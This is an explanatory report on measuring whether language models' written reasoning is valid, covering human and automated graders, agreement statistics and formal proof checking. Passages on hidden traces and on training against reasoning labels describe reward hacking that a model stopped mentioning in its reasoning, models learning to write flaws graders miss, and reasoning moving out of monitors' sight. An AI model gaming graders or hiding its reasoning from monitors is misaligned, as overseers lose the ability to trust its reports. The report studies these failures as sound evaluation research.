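### MATCHA keeps the answer and disturbs the explanation

The balloon example comes from MATCHA, a method that Jiang and colleagues designed to find small changes to a question that disrupt a model's explanation but leave its correct answer unchanged. In an ordinary response the reasoning comes first, so an error in it often changes the answer too. MATCHA instead has the model answer first and then explain.

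It first inserts random tokens into the question, adding about a fifth to its length. It then calculates how sensitive the explanation and the answer are to each inserted token, and replaces those tokens with ones that should change the explanation as much as possible and the answer as little as possible. A language model filters out replacements that change the question's meaning. Another version keeps the words the same and slightly changes the numbers that represent them inside the network.

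The team tested five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on one-step arithmetic, multi-step school mathematics (GSM8K) and general-knowledge questions. They counted only questions the model had answered correctly before the change. Depending on the model and dataset, the model kept the right answer but then gave a bad explanation on 2.1% to 18.9% of these questions with inserted tokens, and on 0% to 33.1% with shifted numbers.

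For Llama-3-8B on GSM8K, the inserted tokens gave this breakdown:

| Outcome after the change | Share of originally correct answers |
|---|---|
| Right answer, explanation still good | 39.0% |
| Right answer, bad explanation | 14.7% |
| Wrong answer | 46.3% |

The right-but-flawed rate here is 14.7 / (39.0 + 14.7), or about 27%. Inserting random tokens without searching for effective ones gave 10.0%, compared with 14.7% with the search, so much of the effect may just come from clutter confusing small models.

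The labels are also unreliable. GPT-3.5-turbo judged the explanations and agreed with human annotators only about 80% of the time. Since bad explanations were a minority, errors this frequent could account for much of the measured rate. At least one of the published examples is misclassified. In it, a dog owner gives away 7 puppies and has 5 left, and the model has to work out how many there were at the start. The correct answer is 12. The model answers 15, then repeatedly calculates 12 in its explanation, and the paper lists this as a right answer with wrong reasoning.

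MATCHA shows that a model can keep giving the correct answer even when its explanation becomes wrong. It cannot show how often this happens in ordinary use, because the model has to answer before explaining and so cannot have derived its answer from the explanation.

### What outsiders can grade when traces are hidden

Researchers need access to a trace to cut or edit it, and outsiders lack that access for many leading models. Arcuschin and colleagues left OpenAI's thinking models out of their study for this reason. Developers keep traces secret partly to prevent distillation, in which another developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy its abilities. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November 2026, also treats protecting exact reasoning traces as a safety matter, particularly for cybersecurity.

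An outsider can still judge whether the final solution is valid, since it is complete in itself and is what the user receives. A summary of the reasoning is harder to interpret because it may leave out a false start, hide a gap, or introduce a mistake that was not in the original. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a flaw in the summary was also in the trace, and a clean summary gives little assurance that the trace was sound. Evaluators can still use reversed questions, because they can count contradictory answers without seeing any reasoning, but they can't see whether the model changed its facts or its argument.

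Even a complete written trace may leave out much of a model's reasoning. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, OpenAI, 2026) found that models reason better without written steps when the base model is better at predicting text, and that some changes in architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can also make models better at controlling what their reasoning contains. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In the institute's tests, GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from about 6 minutes for the best earlier model, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技,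 2026).

If a weak model skips a step and still reaches the right answer, that suggests it guessed or remembered the answer. A stronger model may have worked out the step internally. Both solutions fail under the strict rule, and they should if the task was to give a full argument. But if the right-but-flawed rate rises from one model to the next, the newer model may be writing down less of its reasoning rather than reasoning worse.

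### When the reasoning label becomes a training target

A developer who can label flawed reasoning automatically will be tempted to penalise it in training. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes what happened when a penalty for reward hacking, which means earning a good score without doing the task as intended, was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the passage.

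During training, open discussion of shortcuts, measured by hacking-related terms in the reasoning, fell by 61%, but features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the model's solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who looked only at the reasoning would have thought that the model was improving.

As a rough calculation, suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, about 11 of them without mentioning it. If shortcuts increased by the same 26% as their typical features, it took 126 at the end, about 46 of them without mentioning it. The number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. So the reasoning still revealed most of the shortcuts, but the sharp fall in hacking-related terms was a very misleading measure of how many there were.

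The run was small and not part of any production model. Google compared it with a similar run that computed the penalty without access to the reasoning. Open mentions stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in the first.

The same thing could happen to a validity label. Suppose 30 of 100 correct answers have flawed reasoning, and an automated grader catches 24 of them and never flags a valid solution. The developer then trains the model to avoid being flagged, and the grader now flags only 4. If it still catches 80% of flawed solutions, only 5 remain. But the model may instead have learned to write flaws that the grader misses, and there could still be 30 flawed solutions, 26 of them undetected. The grader flags 4 in either case, and training rewards both changes equally because it rewards any solution that isn't flagged.

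Rewarding sound reasoning can work (see the section on mathematics and science), but a developer should not report progress using the same grader that provided the reward. Human experts, or at least a grader not used in training, need to label a fresh sample.

Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, instead reward reasoning that helps a reader predict the model's output. The method needs no labels and no monitor that the model could learn to evade. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less informative, including one trained against a monitor, and monitoring improved in every case. However, the reward does not directly address validity, because reasoning such as "I will guess 4" helps a reader predict the answer without justifying it.

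### When people rely on the argument itself

A validity label is still useful when the written reasoning may have had little to do with the answer, because people often use the text. A pupil who reads the balloon explanation will learn to count a child who does not exist, whatever the network did internally. An engineer may apply a derivation to new numbers, and a mathematician may want to publish a proof. An invalid argument is a problem for all of them. Mathematicians also often guess a result before proving it, and a valid proof is no less valuable for that.

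Faithfulness matters when someone uses the written reasoning as evidence about the model, for example to predict whether it can handle a different problem or to check that it is behaving safely. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that reasoning traces are better for identifying unreliable outputs than for certifying good ones. The same seems true of validity labels. A flawed argument is a reason to check the answer, but a valid one shows only that the answer follows, not how the model found it.

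## How human graders label reasoning and how well they agree

Two experts can apply the same rule to the same solution and label it differently. How often they disagree depends on the difficulty of the problem and on how the evaluator organises the grading. Some of these grading choices also raise or lower the right-but-flawed rate.

### Setting up the grading

Graders have to be able to follow the mathematics. PRM800K, an OpenAI dataset, contains about 800,000 labels for the steps of solutions that a model based on GPT-4 wrote for MATH problems. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) gave candidate labellers 30 test questions before the main phase and admitted only those who matched the researchers' own labels at least 75% of the time. The researchers continued to include test questions during the main phase and removed labellers whose quality fell too far.

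Olympiad problems demand more expertise from graders. For *ProcessBench*, a set of 3,400 solutions in which experts marked the earliest error, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) recruited people with doctoral-level mathematics who had passed an exam. Even they hesitated when they were unsure how to solve a problem themselves. The annotators Pandit and colleagues hired for Hard2Verify took 90 minutes on average to grade one solution. A grader without the knowledge or the time will probably overlook subtle flaws, which lowers the measured rate of flawed reasoning, but could also wrongly fail a valid argument that is unfamiliar.

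The evaluator then writes the rule and tests it. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had 13 judges label 5,062 model-written proofs as correct or incorrect. All the judges were former IMO contestants or finalists in their countries' IMO selection. Four of them first tested the instructions on about 300 proofs, and the team rewrote the ambiguous parts. The instructions stated which omissions were acceptable, to stop judges from being too strict.

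Graders also need to know what to do when in doubt. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), a study of how models reason about puzzles, has graders mark an error, which raises the reported error rate. Lightman and colleagues allowed a "neutral" label so they could decide later whether to count ambiguous steps as right or wrong. An evaluator could do the same and report the error rate both ways. Judges for the Open Proof Corpus could abstain if a proof was too convoluted. This is sensible, but leaving those proofs out makes the models look better if convoluted proofs are more often wrong.

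If graders label individual steps, someone has to decide where each step begins and ends. Models put line breaks in inconsistent places, so Zheng and colleagues had a language model re-split the ProcessBench solutions into logically complete steps. Under the strict rule, the split should not affect the verdict on a whole solution, because one error anywhere fails it. But it does affect the share of steps marked wrong. One wrong step is 10% of a solution split into ten steps, and 20% if the same text is split into five. The share also depends on whether graders carry errors forward. Pandit and colleagues fail every step that builds on a mistake, and their annotators marked 780 of 1,860 steps (42%) as wrong. The figure would be lower if they had counted only new errors.

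Graders who know which model wrote a solution may expect it to be good or bad. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on the six proof problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). They hid the models' names, but the solutions from five models added after the initial grading were not fully anonymous. Those five included all four models that scored above 5%. The four got 8.0 to 12.6 points out of 42, while the other seven models got 2.0 or less. The judges' expectations are unlikely to explain the whole gap, but they could have contributed. MathArena, a platform that tests models on recent mathematics competitions, had a stronger safeguard for the 2025 Miklós Schweitzer, an undergraduate contest. According to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), the official jury graded the solutions without knowing that a model had written them.

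Whether the answer was right is harder to hide from graders. Lightman and colleagues showed labellers the correct final answer, which could help them notice their own misunderstandings, but not the reference solution, which might have biased them towards one method. Zheng and colleagues showed both because their experts were hesitant. This probably helped the experts find errors, but, as with MathOlympiadEval, graders have a reason to keep looking if they know an answer is wrong and may be less suspicious if they know it is right. Zheng and colleagues also discarded the few solutions (under 1%) that had a wrong answer but no error that the graders could find, so the cell for wrong answers with valid reasoning is empty by design. An evaluator who wants only the right-but-flawed rate might give graders only correct answers, but graders can then guess that every answer is correct. Including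 some wrong answers avoids this.

Two or more graders should label the same solutions without seeing each other's labels. Dekoninck and colleagues did this for about 10% of their proofs, which limits the extra work and still gives an agreement figure. For ProcessBench, three experts labelled each solution. If they disagreed, the team added up to two more experts until three gave the same label. The team discarded the solutions that never got three matching labels, which were about 30% of the total.

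Discarding solutions that graders disagree about can distort the measured rate of flawed reasoning among correct answers. Suppose 40 of 100 correct answers have flawed reasoning, and graders disagree about 16 of those 40 but only 6 of the 60 valid ones. Discarding the disputed solutions lowers the measured rate from 40% to 31% (24 of 78).

### Percent agreement and kappa

Percent agreement is the share of items to which two graders give the same label. It can be high just because one label is much more common than the other. In this example, two graders label 100 solutions:

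| | B flags | B passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A flags** | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| **A passes** | 3 | 92 | 95 |
| **Total** | 5 | 95 | 100 |

They agree on 94 of the 100. But if each had flagged five solutions at random, they would still have agreed on about 90.5, because 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, subtracts this chance agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

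Here, κ = (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. The low value is fair because the graders agreed on only two of the eight solutions they flagged between them. Yet each would report that 5% of solutions were flawed, so matching rates are not evidence that graders agree on which solutions are flawed.

Agreement of 94% would be much more impressive if flaws were common. If two graders both flag 47 of 100 solutions, both pass another 47, and each flag 3 that the other passes, kappa is 0.88.

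Kappa also depends on how common flaws are, even when the graders stay the same. Suppose two graders each catch 90% of flawed solutions and wrongly flag 5% of valid ones, and their mistakes are independent. If half the solutions are flawed, their kappa is about 0.72. If one in twenty is flawed, it is about 0.41. A lower kappa on an easier benchmark therefore does not mean the grading was worse, and evaluators should publish the full two-by-two table of the graders' labels along with kappa.

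Researchers often describe kappas with a scale by Landis and Koch, on which 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" agreement. An overall kappa in that range can include much weaker agreement on some kinds of steps. *PRO-Step* (2026) compares labels from two sets of AI graders (not people) on systems that search for information and then answer a question. The overall kappa was 0.61, but it was 0.82 on answer steps and only 0.12 on reasoning steps, where the graders had to decide whether a thought added "new useful information".

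Fleiss' kappa handles more than two graders, and Krippendorff's alpha also allows for missing labels. For scores on a scale such as 0 to 7, weighted kappa counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. The usual quadratic version squares the difference, so a four-point disagreement counts sixteen times as much as a one-point disagreement.

### Agreement on steps

The 75% figure for PRM800K was a pass mark for matching the researchers' labels. It does not measure how often two labellers agreed.

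For the solutions kept in ProcessBench, the table shows how often the first three experts all gave the same label. GSM8K is school mathematics, and OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH are mostly olympiad-level.

| Source of problems | Solutions with an error | Solutions without an error |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 47.8% | 80.1% |

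Agreement fell as problems got harder, and it was much lower for flawed solutions, partly because experts had to name the same step as the earliest error. Three experts who all thought a solution was flawed but pointed to different steps counted as disagreeing, so agreement on a plain valid-or-flawed label would have been higher.

The table leaves out the discarded solutions, which were the most disputed. Based on its percentages, the first three experts all agreed on about 66% of the 3,400 solutions it covers. If the discarded 30% are included, that falls to about 46% of what they labelled.

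PHANTOM RECALL reports higher figures. Its three evaluators looked for errors in the steps of puzzle solutions, and the three pairs agreed 90%, 93% and 89% of the time. Agreement on every step of a whole solution would be lower. If two graders agreed on 90% of steps and their disagreements were spread at random, they would agree on every step of a ten-step solution only 35% of the time. Disagreements probably cluster in difficult solutions, so the true figure would be higher.

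### Agreement on olympiad proofs

The Open Proof Corpus is the largest of these studies of proof grading. On the roughly 500 proofs that two judges graded, they agreed 90.4% of the time on whether the proof was correct, with an ordinary 95% interval of about 88% to 93%. In the whole corpus, 43% of proofs were correct. If the share was similar among the double-graded proofs, chance agreement was about 51% and kappa was about 0.80. This kappa is far higher than in the example with 94% agreement because neither label was rare.

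Dekoninck and colleagues estimate from the 90.4% agreement rate between judges that each judge mislabels about 5% of proofs. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong. If each errs with probability *p*, then (1 − *p*)² + *p*² = 0.904, which gives *p* ≈ 0.05. The calculation assumes that their mistakes are independent. If the same subtle error tends to fool both judges, they will agree on the wrong label, and the true error rate will be above 5%.

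Graders find it harder to agree on a score than on pass or fail. For *Proof or Bluff?*, two judges independently scored each solution from 0 to 7, using a marking scheme written for each problem. The judges had practised grading on three problems from the previous year. The published results average the judges' scores, so they do not show how closely the judges agreed. An average of 3.5 could come from a 3 and a 4 or from a 0 and a 7.

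Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, measured agreement on the same six problems. They took correct solutions, planted errors that should lower the score by a chosen number of points, and had two experts grade the 48 results. They later had two experts grade another 50 solutions from a wider set of competitions, in which a language model had planted the errors.

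| | Errors planted by people | Errors planted by a model |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions | 48 | 50 |
| Same score | 58% | 51% |
| Within one point | 85% | 100% |
| Weighted kappa | 0.76 | 0.78 |

The experts gave different scores to almost half of the solutions, but the differences were mostly small. Small differences can still matter, depending on how the evaluator turns scores into validity labels. If only 7 out of 7 counts as valid, a 6 from one expert and a 7 from the other lead to opposite labels.

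Agreement on ordinary model solutions may well differ. Ospanov and colleagues planted errors to match specific deductions in the marking scheme, which probably made the errors easier to score consistently. They also chose the target scores at random, so the solutions varied widely in quality, which tends to raise kappa. In *Proof or Bluff?*, most solutions scored close to zero. Two judges would agree on many of those, but that wouldn't show they could agree on difficult cases.

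### Missed errors and disputes about the rule

Graders can disagree because one overlooked something, or because they interpret the rule differently. *Proof or Bluff?* has examples that could cause either kind of disagreement. In one solution, Claude 3.7 proved a claim for one coefficient of a polynomial and then, "continuing this logic", asserted it for all of them. A tired grader might miss this error, but would probably accept it was one once a colleague pointed it out. OpenAI's o3-mini often skipped essential steps by calling them trivial. Two graders could both notice such a gap and still disagree about whether the proof should fail because of it.

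The simplest way to tell a missed error from a dispute about the labeling rule is to have graders write down their reasons and then show them each other's. If one of them says "I didn't see that", that grader missed the error. If they agree about what the solution does but still want different labels, they disagree about the rule.

A coordinator reviewed disagreements throughout the Open Proof Corpus project and found that most came from overlooked errors, so extra graders or more time would have helped, but clearer instructions would not. Missed errors also inflate the share of proofs marked correct, because a judge who overlooks an error passes a flawed proof. A rough calculation, assuming that all the disagreements came from missed errors, suggests that each judge missed about 8% of the flawed proofs and that the true share of correct proofs was about 38%, not 43%.

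Adding graders does not resolve a dispute about what the rule means, because a majority vote would only show which interpretation is more popular. The evaluator should clarify the rule and have the affected solutions graded again, or report the rate under both interpretations. Some cases may still be unclear. The experts who applied the tested-ability rule for Ren and colleagues marked some of their own labels as borderline.

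### Labels settled by discussion or self-review

Many datasets publish only the final labels. In Hard2Verify, one annotator labelled each solution, and three rounds of review followed to resolve disagreements. Guo and colleagues reviewed the MathOlympiadEval labels in a similar way. Review probably makes the labels more accurate, but it cannot show whether another team would assign the same ones. A reviewer who sees an existing label may accept it even if they would have chosen a different one on their own, and graders who discuss a disagreement may defer to the more senior or more confident person.

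*Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (2019), a study of how machine-learning papers describe their training data, shows how hard it is to interpret agreement after a review. In the first round, its annotators labelled 164 papers and all gave the same label 66.67% of the time. This rose to 84.80% in a second round, after the team had revised the instructions. The increase does not show how much the new instructions helped, because the annotators had also seen a summary of the first labels, and as few as two people re-examined each paper, compared with five in the first round. It is easier for two people to agree than for five.

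Removing unreliable annotators can make agreement higher than it would be among a new group. *MathDebugger* (2025), a dataset of errors in synthetic mathematics problems, excludes everyone whose accuracy against the settled labels is below 90%. This removes careless annotators, but it could also remove careful ones who interpreted the rule differently.

Ren and colleagues had one expert label each of their 300 solutions and then review their own labels. The review catches slips, but the expert still has the same gaps in knowledge and interpretation of the rule. When an automated grader disagrees with these labels, readers can't tell how often a second expert would have disagreed too.

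To measure reproducibility, an evaluator needs a second group to label a random sample without seeing the first group's labels or notes. If the published labels come from discussion, the second group should also discuss its disagreements, so that both sets of labels are settled before they are compared. Keeping each grader's original label takes almost no effort and lets others also calculate how well the graders agreed before discussion.

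## How automated graders label reasoning and where they fail

Experts can need more than an hour to grade one hard solution, so large evaluations mostly rely on automated graders, which are language models or trained scorers that label another model's reasoning. Two rates describe how well a grader works, and neither means much without the other. Sensitivity is the share of flawed solutions that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of valid solutions that it passes. When Yeadon and colleagues had eight models look for errors in physics solutions, DeepSeek V4 Flash had the highest sensitivity, 97.2%, but it passed only 7.8% of the valid solutions.

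### One judge for the whole solution

The simplest automated grader is a single language model that reads the problem, the full solution and the grading rule. It usually writes an analysis and then a verdict. Yeadon and colleagues also asked their grader for the number of the first wrong step, a confidence from 0 to 100 and a one-sentence reason.

The wording of the prompt may bias the verdict. Guo and colleagues' baseline prompt on MathOlympiadEval told the judge to write an analysis "explaining how the proof correctly solves the problem" before deciding whether the proof was correct, so the judge had to argue for a pass first.

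*AdvancedMathBench* tests judges on harder material. Its proof-checking part, VerifierBench, contains 888 model-written proofs for advanced mathematics problems. Experts read each proof to the end and separated fatal errors, which break the argument, from recoverable ones such as a slip in notation. The judges had to give a verdict and explain it. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, then compared each explanation with the experts' notes, and its assessments matched those of human experts 96.7% of the time.

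| Judge | Valid proofs passed | Invalid proofs flagged | Invalid proofs flagged with a sound explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

Claude Opus 4.8 passed nearly all the valid proofs, but also 62% of the invalid ones. GPT-5.5 caught far more errors but was sometimes too strict. In 94 of the 95 cases where it rejected a valid proof, it had penalised something harmless, such as a conventional omission or unusual notation. The team deliberately kept proofs on which repeated automated checks had disagreed, so these judges would probably do better on a random sample.

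The last column is lower for every judge. Across all 11 models tested, sensitivity fell by an average of 12.3 points when the explanation also had to be right, because judges sometimes reached the right verdict through bad reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the best overall score, at only 65.1. This score is the harmonic mean of the rates for valid and invalid proofs, with explanations checked.

A model that writes proofs well may not judge them well. On 31 problems that appeared in both parts of the benchmark, skill at writing proofs correlated strongly with the ability to reject invalid ones (rank correlation 0.78) but only weakly with the overall judging score (0.21).

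### Checking one step at a time

Guo and colleagues built ParaStepVerifier, which checks each step of a solution separately and passes the solution only if every step passes. It first splits the solution into steps, joining any shorter than 12 tokens to a neighbour. For each step, a language model receives the problem and the whole solution, and checks whether the step follows from the problem and the earlier steps, using later steps only for context. The model also works through a checklist of errors that covers guessing, circular reasoning, mishandled inequalities and other logical fallacies.

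With Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge, this raised the F1 score on MathOlympiadEval from 75.9% to 83.4%. F1 is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision (the share of flagged solutions that are flawed). A poor grader can still get a high F1 when flaws are common. On the 146 problems with a final answer, 88 solutions were flawed, so a grader that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 75%. The comparison is rough because the published scores also cover the 58 proof problems, but the single judge may have been little better than flagging everything.

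Guo and colleagues also tested the splitting and the checklist separately:

| Judge | Whole solution | Split into steps | Whole solution with checklist | Split, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 52.9% | 57.6% | 66.7% | 74.3% |
| o1-mini | 60.8% | 68.6% | 65.2% | 71.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.8% | 71.6% | 77.1% | 82.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 75.9% | 73.7% | 82.8% | 83.4% |

For Gemini 2.0 Flash, almost all of the gain came from the checklist, and splitting without it lowered the score slightly. Adding splitting to the checklist raised the other three judges' scores by about 6 to 8 points. The checklist is worth trying first because it needs no extra model calls. The full method raised the estimated cost of grading the dataset with Gemini 2.0 Flash from $0.37 to $0.97, still far less than the $9.32 for Gemini 2.5 Pro as a single judge, which reached an F1 of 83.3%.

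Yeadon and colleagues got a worse result from a different kind of step-by-step checking, in which graders saw the solution only up to the current step. Average balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) fell from 63.7% for whole solutions to 61.4%, and the share of errors missed rose from 38.3% to 42.2%. The test changed several things at once, so hiding the later steps may not be the only cause.

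False alarms also add up when a grader fails any solution with a flagged step. If the grader wrongly flags 3% of valid steps, and its mistakes are independent, it will fail 26% of valid ten-step solutions.

### Process reward models

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) describes a process reward model as a classifier that reads a solution up to a given step and estimates the probability that the text so far contains an error. Other versions estimate the probability that the step is right. Evaluators need a cut-off to turn these probabilities into a label, for example failing any solution in which a step's probability of being right is below 0.5.

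The quality of a trained grader depends on its training labels. Human labels such as those in PRM800K are expensive, so developers often use Monte Carlo estimation. They have a language model continue the solution many times from a given step and count how often it reaches the right answer. If 8 of 10 continuations do, the step gets a score of 0.8. This score measures how often the model can still reach the answer after the step, not whether the step is valid. A strong model may notice and correct a mistake in the step, which gives the invalid step a high score.

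*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that these models often give high scores to plausible but wrong steps. It attributes this partly to training data that is unbalanced because even failed solutions usually contain many correct steps before their first serious error.

### What a formal proof checker can certify

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. The user states a theorem and builds a proof from commands called tactics, which reduce the goal to simpler ones. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) explains that a core program called the kernel then checks that the result is a valid proof of the original theorem. This check doesn't use a language model, and if the proof passes, the formal statement follows from its stated assumptions.

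Models and people mostly reason in ordinary language, so a language model has to translate the reasoning into Lean, and Lean cannot check whether the translation is faithful. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. One faulty translation omits the condition that the set is not empty. The statement is then false, because a function on an empty set has no maximum, so a grader could reject a sound argument. Another translation reverses the order of "there is" and "for every". The theorem becomes the claim that for every point there is some point with a value at least as high, which is trivially true because both can be the same point. A grader could pass a bad argument because Lean proved this weaker claim instead of the theorem.

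Translation errors were common when *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tested a translation agent on 227 university-level statements. Lean accepted 87.2% of the translations as well-formed, but only 57.7% also passed a faithfulness test, which required two language models to agree. Human reviewers confirmed that 23.8 points of the 29.5-point gap were real translation errors.

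Even if the problem is translated faithfully, a Lean proof of the answer does not show that the written solution is valid. Suppose a right triangle has a hypotenuse of 5 and a leg of 3, and a flawed solution averages the two numbers to get 4. Lean can prove that the missing leg is 4, but the proof would use the Pythagorean theorem. Lean can also prove that the missing leg equals the average of 3 and 5, because this is true for this triangle. The flaw appears only if the translation states the general rule behind the step, that the missing leg is *always* the average, which is false.

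*Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) reports a similar mismatch when a model wrote a complete Lean proof after its ordinary reasoning. Few of the proofs compiled, and those that did were typically a single automated command that bore little resemblance to the written steps. A translator can also repair a mistake without mentioning it. In *LeanSide*, a system that checks students' proofs, Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) treat this as a failure even when the repaired proof is valid, because the student needs to know about the mistake.

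Two systems try to keep the translation close to the text. *HERMES* (2025) translates each step into Lean, translates the Lean back into ordinary language, and has a language model compare the two versions before it attempts a proof. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSieve*, split a proof into small steps and write out what each suspicious step has to establish. A language model scores the translation on whether it preserves the premises, the conclusion and the overall meaning:

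Faithfulness = √(premises × conclusion) × overall meaning

A translation that keeps the conclusion intact but only half of the premises, and scores 0.9 for overall meaning, has a faithfulness of √0.5 × 0.9, or about 0.64. FaithSieve revises translations that score too low. The check on each step can also end as "inconclusive", since failing to find a proof does not show that a claim is false.

FaithSieve correctly identified the first wrong step, or correctly accepted the proof, in 81.4% of 350 olympiad-style proofs, compared with 72.3% for GPT-5.4 judging the proofs directly. On 200 university-level proofs, the figures were 84.5% and 75.0%. These are useful gains, but FaithSieve still relies on a language model to choose what Lean should check and to judge whether the translation is faithful. Lean guarantees only that the formal proof of the translated statement is valid.

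### Right answers with planted flaws

*An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether graders examine the reasoning at all when the final answer is right. A grader that can solve the problem might just check that the solution's answer matches its own. The paper's dataset, Valid-Answer-Invalid-Reasoning (VAIR), contains 1,001 mathematics problems with solutions that keep the original answer but have a flaw planted in the reasoning. The problems come from GSM8K, MATH and ProcessBench, and the researchers checked every altered item by hand.

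| Flaw | How the team made it | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Missing premise | Delete a necessary fact from the question but leave the solution as it was | 258 |
| Shuffled reasoning | Put the steps in a random order | 259 |
| Missing reasoning | Remove an essential step | 228 |
| Circular reasoning | Have Gemini 3 Flash write a solution that asserts the answer without deriving it | 256 |

Each of the two control sets had 861 solutions, one with valid reasoning and right answers and the other with flawed reasoning and wrong answers. Nine reasoning models graded all three sets from 0 to 3 and also solved the original problems. A grade of 3 meant that the solution had no flaws, so the team counted a 3 as correct for a valid solution and anything lower as correct for a flawed one.

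The team also recruited 195 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Each person solved three problems and graded nine solutions, using the same grading instructions and examples the models were given.

| | Problems solved | Valid solutions passed | Flawed solutions with wrong answers flagged | VAIR solutions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80.8% | 83.1% | 80.3% | 74.5% |
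| Nine models | at least 94.7% | at least 90.5% | at least 97.4% | 25.2% to 83.4% |

Of the nine models, OpenAI's o1 had the lowest VAIR score, 25.2%, and Claude Fable 5 had the highest, 83.4%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.9% and GPT-5 scored 51.6%. GPT-5 gave full marks to nearly half of the flawed solutions, even though it could solve almost all the problems. People were only 6.3 points worse at grading VAIR solutions than at solving problems.

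The comparison with people needs some care because people graded only GSM8K items, while the models also graded harder problems from MATH, on which they did worse. People were also stricter in general and failed about 17% of the valid solutions. Their balanced accuracy across valid and VAIR solutions was about 79%, compared with 71% to 74% for GPT-5 and at least 87% for Claude Fable 5, the best model.

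Process reward models had the same weakness. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B flagged 93.8% of the flawed solutions with wrong answers but only 67.8% of the VAIR solutions. It flagged 91% of the circular solutions and 49% of those with a missing step. Sun and colleagues suggest that Monte Carlo labels may be partly responsible, because a strong model can fill in a missing step and still reach the right answer.

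### Does the right answer bias the grader?

The drop from the control set to VAIR does not by itself prove that the right answer misleads the grader. The control solutions contain ordinary mistakes such as bad arithmetic, while many VAIR solutions contain only true statements that are incomplete or out of order. Those flaws may be harder to spot whether or not the final answer is correct. Sun and colleagues looked for more direct evidence in three ways.

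Claude Haiku 5.5 sorted the graders' reasoning traces, or summaries where the developer hides the full trace, by how the grader worked and how it handled the flaw in the solution. Graders often solved the problem themselves and confirmed the answer. Some then missed the flaw, while others noticed something odd but excused it. In one VAIR item, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The solution calculates that 40 miles remain after the first stop, then skips the step of subtracting 15 and states that the stops are 25 miles apart. DeepSeek-R1 noticed the missing step but reasoned that the student must have done it "internally", and gave full marks.

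These excuses largely disappeared when the answer was wrong. Haiku's classification is rough, though. On 100 traces, it matched human labels only 73% of the time for the grader's method and 75% for how the grader handled the flaw. A grader's written reasoning may also not reflect what determined its verdict.

The team then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads information from a network's internal activity, on solutions that an open model, GPT-oss-20B, had graded correctly. On new solutions that the model had also graded correctly, the probe could tell valid from flawed reasoning about 89% of the time. When the model had wrongly passed a flawed solution, the probe also classified it as valid more than half the time.

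This result is less informative than it seems because the probe may have learned to predict the model's verdict instead of the solution's validity. In the training examples, the model passed every valid solution and failed every flawed one, so the two always matched. A probe that had learned the verdict would be wrong on exactly the solutions the model misjudged. Probes trained on all the groups together flagged 84% of the shuffled solutions, while GPT-oss-20B itself flagged only 23%. This suggests that the model often encoded some information about the flaw that its verdicts did not reflect.

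In a final, causal test, the team took VAIR solutions that a model had wrongly passed and made copies with a final answer that was too high by one. While the model graded the original, they replaced the model's internal activity at the answer with the activity from the altered copy, a method called patching. The reasoning in the text stayed the same. In four open models, 52% to 86% of the verdicts changed from pass to fail.

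Patching shows that the right answer helped these flawed solutions pass, but not that the grader would otherwise have found their flaws. The patched model was in effect grading a solution with a wrong answer, which it should fail anyway. In one published example, GPT-oss-20B had accepted an algebra solution that consisted of grand-sounding principles and no derivation. After patching, it failed the solution because a coefficient was 22 instead of 21, and the quoted verdict did not mention the missing derivation.

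### Are the planted flaws really flaws?

Many teachers would accept the cyclist solution because subtracting 15 from 40 is easy to do mentally. Yeadon and colleagues would also pass it, because their rule allows such gaps. People were close to chance on VAIR solutions with a missing step, so they evidently did not agree that these solutions should fail. The instructions mentioned "logical leaps" as a reason for a low grade, but none of the six examples showed a missing step.

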